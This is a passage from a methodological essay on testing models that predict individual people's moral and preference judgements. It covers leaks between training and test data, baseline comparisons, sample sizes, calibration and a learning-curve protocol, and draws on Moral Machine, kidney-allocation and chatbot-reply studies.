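| A kind of dilemma absent from training | The person applies similar weights more widely | Whether the preferences last |
| Answers given weeks later | The preferences were more than a passing state | Whether the person would endorse them on reflection |

The easiest test is to hold back some of a person's answers to one kind of scenario and check whether the model predicts them, as Kim and colleagues did with Moral Machine visitors and Dickerson and colleagues did with people asked about kidney allocation. A model can pass this test with badly wrong weights. If the elderly people in both the training and the test scenarios are exactly the ones crossing on red, a model with the weights of Anna's double will predict Anna's answers as well as a model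 with her own weights.

Testing on new combinations of features exposes this kind of error. The researcher picks two features, such as "old" and "crossing on red", and puts every scenario that has both in the test set. The training set still contains elderly people at crossings without a signal and younger people crossing on red, so the model can learn both weights. The test then shows whether adding the two weights gives the right prediction. Adding them can give the wrong one, as Agrawal and colleagues found with the pregnant woman and the cat.

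A researcher also has to decide whether the test scenarios should be new only to the individual or to everyone in the data. If Anna hasn't answered a scenario but thousands of others have, the group data already contain the typical answer. To avoid this, the researcher has to remove the scenario from everyone's training data, as *Morality is Contextual* (2025) does. The study sorts scenarios into contexts according to how people judge them, then uses a language model to look for features that distinguish the contexts, such as whether the victim consented. It fits the weights of these features 25 times, each time leaving out two scenarios for testing. A strict test would also keep the omitted scenarios from influencing the choice of features. Higashi's gains on faces and artworks also come from tests with unseen items, though they concern taste rather than morality.

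To test the model on a kind of dilemma absent from training, the researcher could leave every Moral Machine scenario that sets the young against the old out of the training data. Anna's other answers contain little direct evidence about age, so an individual model would have to rely mainly on the covariances between weights to beat the group model on these scenarios. A harder test would train the model on driverless-car dilemmas and test it on choices between kidney patients. The two domains share some features, such as age, but others, such as drinking, have no counterpart. A poor result would be hard to interpret, because Anna may care about age in a transplant decision but not in a road accident. None of the moral studies discussed so far has run this harder test with models of individuals.

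Keswani and colleagues came closest to testing models on answers given weeks later, by training networks on one session and testing them on later ones. Errors rose most clearly for the 153 least stable people. But the study lasted at most two weeks, and its measure is based on the number of questions rather than days, so the effects of fatigue and the passage of time are hard to separate.

Testing a group model on the same later answers would help show whether Anna has become less consistent or her preferences have changed. If she has only become less consistent, both models get worse and the gap between them shrinks in proportion. With one extra random reversal in every ten answers, for example, the gap shrinks to 80% of its former size. If her preferences have changed, the individual model could lose its lead entirely while the group model does as well as before.

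### Three leaks

A leak occurs when information about the test answers influences the model or the choice of model. It can make even a worthless model look accurate.

One leak occurs when the group data include the tested person. Suppose the group's prediction for a scenario is the majority answer of three people, one of whom is Anna. Even if all three answer by tossing a coin, the majority will match Anna's answer 75% of the time. The effect is tiny in a group of a million, but it matters in small studies. If Anna's test answers leak only into the group model, the individual model's gain over it looks too small, but if they leak into the individual model's prior, the gain can look too large. The safest solution is to exclude the people used for testing from the group data.

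Another leak comes from using the test answers to choose settings, such as the strength of a penalty or the number of gradient steps. Suppose a researcher tries 64 versions of a model on 1,950 test answers, and each has a true accuracy of 75%. If their errors were independent, the best version would appear about two percentage points more accurate than it is. Versions tested on the same answers make many of the same errors, so the exaggeration is usually smaller, but it can still be as large as the gain the researcher hopes to find. Choosing the settings on a separate set of people avoids the problem.

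The third leak occurs when a scenario in the test set has a near-copy in the training set. The kidney data in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* show how much this can matter. In these data, 23% of comparisons repeated a question the person had already answered. The study split each person's comparisons into training and test sets without keeping copies together, and compared the usual choice model with a larger one that added a squared term for each feature.

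| Kidney comparisons | Usual choice model | With squared features | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 87.8% | 89.1% | +1.3 points |
| Repeated questions (23%) | 89.9% | 92.5% | +2.6 points |
| The rest (calculated from the other rows) | about 87.2% | about 88.1% | about +0.9 points |

Nearly half of the larger model's advantage came from the repeated questions. The model may have partly memorised people's answers to them, although it could also have done better on them for some other reason. A researcher can prevent this kind of leak by keeping all copies of a scenario on the same side of the split, including copies that only swap left and right.

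### What to compare the individual model with

Even without leaks, an accuracy of 80% says little about whether a model has learned anything personal. Four comparisons help to find out.

| Comparison | What goes into it | What it means if it does as well as the individual model |
|---|---|---|
| Group model | Other people's answers | The person's own answers added nothing |
| Own answers without a prior | Only this person's answers | The group added nothing |
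| Most frequent answer | How often this person gave each answer | The individual model may have learned only a habit |
| Someone else's answers | The same method, with another person's answers | Any person's answers would have helped as much |

The group model should be of the same type as the individual model, or the comparison will mix the effect of personal data with the effect of a different method. Keswani and colleagues compared their individual networks with GPT-2, a 2019 language model, which they fine-tuned on half of everyone's pooled kidney answers. GPT-2 made more errors than the individual networks in all four groups of participants. But GPT-2 is a different type of model, and the individual networks were trained on 80% of each person's answers, so the difference in errors doesn't measure the gain from personal data alone.

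Always predicting a person's most frequent answer is a simple but important baseline. If Anna lets the car stay on course in 65% of her scenarios, always predicting "stay" will be right 65% of the time. This baseline reflects a real tendency of Anna's, but it doesn't show how she weighs children against elderly people. The researcher should identify her most frequent answer from the training data, since using the test data would give the baseline a small unfair advantage.

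For the comparison with someone else's answers, the researcher gives the method Ben's eight answers and tests the resulting model on Anna. Everything else stays the same, including the group data. If Ben's answers work as well as Anna's, the benefit probably comes from having more examples of the task. Ben might happen to resemble Anna, so the researcher should average over many other people. Byrne and colleagues used a stricter version in which they also repeated the meta-learning with mismatched histories.

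### A worked case with chatbot replies

He, Qi and colleagues (2026) made several of these comparisons in *PERSONAJUDGE*, using judgements about chatbot replies rather than moral dilemmas. They collected 4,200 judgements from 32 trained annotators. In one task, annotators chose the more helpful of two replies, and in the other the more harmless, with "neutral" also allowed. Each task had 21 annotators, ten of whom did both, and each annotator judged 100 pairs per task.

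For each person, He and colleagues reserved 60 judgements for testing and drew examples from the other 40. They gave a language model one, two, four or eight examples and asked it to predict that person's next judgement. The model first predicted whether the person had a preference and, if so, then predicted which reply they preferred. Some versions added a record of the person's clicks and mouse movements, or the reasons the person gave while watching a replay of their own session. The four models tested, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, date from 2024 or the first half of 2025.

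The comparison with someone else's examples gave these accuracies, averaged over all models and types of example:

| Examples | Harmlessness: own | Harmlessness: other people's | Helpfulness: own | Helpfulness: other people's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.3% | 44.5% | 49.6% | 45.6% |
| 2 | 47.1% | 44.7% | 51.6% | 47.3% |
| 4 | 49.6% | 45.4% | 52.2% | 47.4% |
| 8 | 50.1% | 46.0% | 52.5% | 48.3% |

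A person's own examples helped more overall, by 2.8 points on harmlessness and 4.4 on helpfulness. Both differences were statistically significant. Of the 21 people, 15 had better results with their own examples on harmlessness and 20 did on helpfulness. So the examples contained personal information that the models could use.

On harmlessness, the advantage appeared only with two or more examples, as one would expect if the models were gradually learning about the person. He and colleagues describe the same growth for both tasks, but on helpfulness the gap was already four points with one example and hardly changed afterwards. Part of this gap may come from a special rule for two people who almost never answered "neutral" on helpfulness. For them, the procedure skipped the question of whether they had a preference. That rule is itself personal information, and the predictions made from most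 other people's examples didn't have it. But two people out of 21 are unlikely to account for the whole gap.

The other comparisons were less favourable. These figures cover only items on which at least two of the three annotators agreed:

| Prediction | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Majority answer of the item's three annotators | 79.8% | 76.7% |
| The person's most frequent answer | 50.2% | 46.4% |
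| PersonaJudge, average of all versions | 49.0% | 52.7% |
| Most frequent answer of all annotators together | 45.1% | 34.3% |

On harmlessness, PersonaJudge did not beat a rule that gave the same answer for every item a person judged. On helpfulness, it beat that rule by 6.3 points, but the lead fell to 4.2 points when He and colleagues used all test items, and it was not statistically significant (p = 0.14).

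The choice of examples may explain the failure on harmlessness. To predict whether a person had a preference, He and colleagues chose equal numbers of neutral and non-neutral examples where possible. In these examples, someone who answered "neutral" 80% of the time therefore looked much like someone who did so 20% of the time. People answered "neutral" to 44% of the harmlessness items, but the language models predicted it for only 10% to 20%. A follow-up could test this explanation by giving the models each person's answer frequencies along with the examples.

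The majority row has the first kind of leak, because one of the three annotators is the person whose answer the majority is supposed to predict. If all three chose at random from the three possible answers, the majority answer would still match that person's 71% of the time on items with a majority. The 79.8% and 76.7% therefore greatly overstate how well other people's opinions predict an individual's.

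He and colleagues also looked at the items on which a person disagreed with the majority. PersonaJudge predicted the person's answer in 36.7% of these cases on harmlessness and 36.0% on helpfulness. This is weak evidence that it learned the individual's preferences, because a random guess among three answers is right 33.3% of the time. He and colleagues treat it as decisive because predicting the majority answer always fails on these items. The comparison with other people's examples is much stronger evidence.

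The best harmlessness result was 58.1%, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet with eight examples and the person's reasons. That is 9.9 points above the same model without examples and well above the result of always predicting the person's most frequent answer. However, it was the best of 64 versions scored on the same test answers. After a correction for the number of versions, only three were still significantly better than the same language model without examples on harmlessness, and none on helpfulness. Testing the chosen version on new judgements would show how much of its lead was due to chance.

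A model tested on a new kind of dilemma could do fairly well just by learning how readily someone answers "neutral". Among the ten people who did both tasks, rates of neutral answers correlated strongly between the tasks (0.73), while the accuracy of predictions about them correlated only weakly (0.18). Ten people are too few for a firm conclusion. The study also didn't ask anyone to repeat a judgement later, so the highest accuracy a model could reach is unknown.

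### How many answers a test needs

Five test answers are far too few to judge Anna's own model. If its true accuracy is 75%, the standard error is

√(0.75 × 0.25 / 5) = 0.19

or 19 percentage points. The model has a 24% chance of getting all five right and a 37% chance of getting three or fewer right. If it gets four right, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from 28% to over 99%. A ranking of people by how well the model predicts them would therefore mostly reflect luck.

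Pooling the results of many people reduces the error. It also helps to test both models on the same answers, which is called a paired comparison. When both are right or both are wrong, the answer doesn't favour either, so only the answers on which they disagree count. Suppose they disagree on 10% of answers, and the individual model is right on 60% of those. The individual gain is then

10% × (60% − 40%) = 2 percentage points

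The number of disagreements needed to detect such a gain is approximately

(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(s(1 − s)))² / (s − 0.5)²

where s is the share of disagreements on which the individual model is right. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gain (80% power). For s = 0.6, the formula gives 194 disagreements. Since only one answer in ten is a disagreement, the test needs about 1,950 answers, or 390 people with five each. If the researcher tested the two models on different people instead, detecting a rise from 75% to 77% would take about 7,150 answers for each model.

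| Models disagree on | Individual model right on those | Individual gain | Answers needed | People with five answers each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 70% | 2 points | 950 | 190 |
| 10% | 60% | 2 points | 1,950 | 390 |
| 20% | 55% | 2 points | 3,900 | 780 |
| 10% | 55% | 1 point | 7,800 | 1,560 |
| 10% | 75% | 5 points | 300 | 60 |

A two-point gain is easier to detect when the individual model rarely departs from the group but is usually right when it does. Detecting the same gain for Anna alone would take about 1,950 test answers from her, or 150 Moral Machine sessions. Five answers from each of 390 people can validate the method, but not any one person's model.

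### Allowing for people and scenarios

These numbers treat every answer as independent, but answers from the same person are not. If the individual model has the wrong sign for one of Clara's weights, it will probably make several related errors about her. With k test answers per person, and a correlation of ρ between the results for any two of them, the number of answers needed rises by a factor of

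1 + (k − 1)ρ

If ρ is 0.1 and each person gives five test answers, the factor is 1.4, and the test needs 2,730 answers from 546 people. With 36 answers each, the factor is 4.5, and the test needs about 8,800 answers but only 244 people. The real value of ρ is unknown until someone measures it on similar data.

A simple way to allow for this clustering is to calculate one individual gain per person and treat each person as a single observation, as He and colleagues did with their 21 people per task. Another is the bootstrap, which draws people at random from the sample with replacement, keeps each person's answers together, and recalculates the average gain. Repeating this thousands of times shows how much the gain might vary in a new sample of people.

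Scenarios can cause clustering too. If every respondent answers the same 14 scenarios, one unusual scenario affects everybody's result, and recruiting more people won't correct it. A model with random effects handles both sources. For answers on which the two models disagree, it can take the form

log-odds that the individual model is right = g + vᵢ + rₜ

Here g is the individual model's average advantage on the log-odds scale, vᵢ is how far person i differs from that average, and rₜ is how far scenario t differs from it. A g of zero means no average advantage, and a g of about 0.41 corresponds to a success rate of 60%. The method estimates how widely v and r vary, much as a hierarchical choice model estimates how widely people's weights vary. The uncertainty in g then reflects both kinds of variation.

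Keswani and colleagues analysed how consistently people answered repeated kidney questions, using random effects for people and scenarios. After allowing for how difficult each person was expected to find each scenario, they estimated more than three times as much variation between people as between scenarios (0.131 against 0.039). The scenario figure is imprecise because only six scenarios were repeated. In Moral Machine data, few people see exactly the same dilemma, so the scenario effect could represent the dilemma's theme instead.

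### Are the probabilities right?

A choice model predicts probabilities, and accuracy measures only whether those probabilities fall on the right side of 50%. A model is calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the answers it gives an 80% probability turn out as predicted. To check this, a researcher sorts the predictions into bands and compares the average prediction in each band with the share that came true. Five answers from Anna are too few to fill the bands, so this check also needs many people. With 1,950 answers split equally into ten bands, the standard error of a share near 80% is about three percentage points.

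The Moral Machine results in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* show that individual models can predict better than chance and still be far too confident. The study fitted a separate choice model to each of 200 people, with 20 character features and no group prior. The models predicted 60.1% of held-out answers correctly, but their average log-loss (negative log-likelihood) was 1.005, worse than the 0.693 they would have scored by giving each option a 50% probability. If they had made the same choices but always with 60% confidence, their log-loss would have been 0.67. Adding squared features lowered accuracy to 58.6% and raised log-loss to 2.024.

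A common remedy is to divide every U by the same number before applying the logistic function, which moves all the probabilities towards 50% without changing which outcome the model favours. The researcher should choose that number using data from people who are not in the test.

A model can be well calibrated without having learned anything about individuals. In the divided group, 73% of people always save the infant and the rest never do. A group model that predicts 73% for everybody is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of people. Its average log-loss is 0.58, while a model that predicted each person's choice correctly and with certainty would score zero. Reporting log-loss along with accuracy and calibration would reveal this difference.

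### A protocol for a learning curve

A learning curve shows how a model's accuracy changes with the number of personal answers in its training data. Kim and colleagues varied the size of the group but always used eight answers per person. To vary the number of personal answers, a researcher needs people who have answered many scenarios. The subset of Moral Machine respondents in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* would be a good starting point, since each has between 100 and 500 responses.

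1. Screen out bots, remove repeated and mirrored scenarios from each person's list, and keep people with at least 100 decisions left. The public Moral Machine file has two rows for each decision, so it is important to count decisions rather than rows. This may be why the study reports an average of only 69 comparisons per person in its test of individual models.
2. Randomly assign 250 people to the test and another 250 to the choice of settings. Everyone else, including visitors with fewer answers, forms the group.
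3. Reserve each test person's last 36 decisions for testing. From the first 64, draw training sets of 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 decisions, with each set containing the smaller ones. Repeat the draws 20 times and average the results, so that they don't depend on which answers happened to come first.
4. For each training set, fit the hierarchical model and the model without a prior. Fit the hierarchical model again with the same number of answers from each of ten other people. Add the group model and the person's most frequent answer, and use the same features wherever a model needs features.
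5. Choose the penalties and other settings separately for each number of answers, using only the 250 people reserved for this purpose.
6. Calculate each model's accuracy and log-loss for every test person. Average the individual gains, and use a bootstrap over people to estimate their uncertainty.

The test set contains 9,000 answers, enough to detect a gain of two points if the models disagree on 10% of answers and ρ is 0.1. Researchers can also replace the hierarchical model with a fine-tuned network and use its pretrained version as the group model.

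If the individual model beats the group model after eight answers, and the version given other people's answers doesn't, then eight answers are enough to learn something specific to that person. Once the model without a prior overtakes the group model, a person's own answers alone predict them better than the group's do. That probably takes well over 50 answers. The models without a prior scored 60.1% with about 55 training answers each, whereas Agrawal and colleagues' pooled choice model with 20 character weights scored 73.2%. The two studies tested different people, so the 13-point gap is only a rough guide.

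People who make 100 decisions on the site are probably not typical, so the researcher should repeat the measurements at four and eight answers with ordinary visitors, using the last five answers of each session as the test. Under the same assumptions as before, this requires about 550 people.

The researcher can also use the same respondents' answers to test the model on new combinations of features and on a theme missing from its training, if those scenarios are removed from everyone's training data. Testing on answers given weeks later would require a new study that invites people back after a fixed interval. That study should repeat some scenarios to measure how consistent each person's answers are, because this consistency limits how well a model can be expected to predict their later answers.
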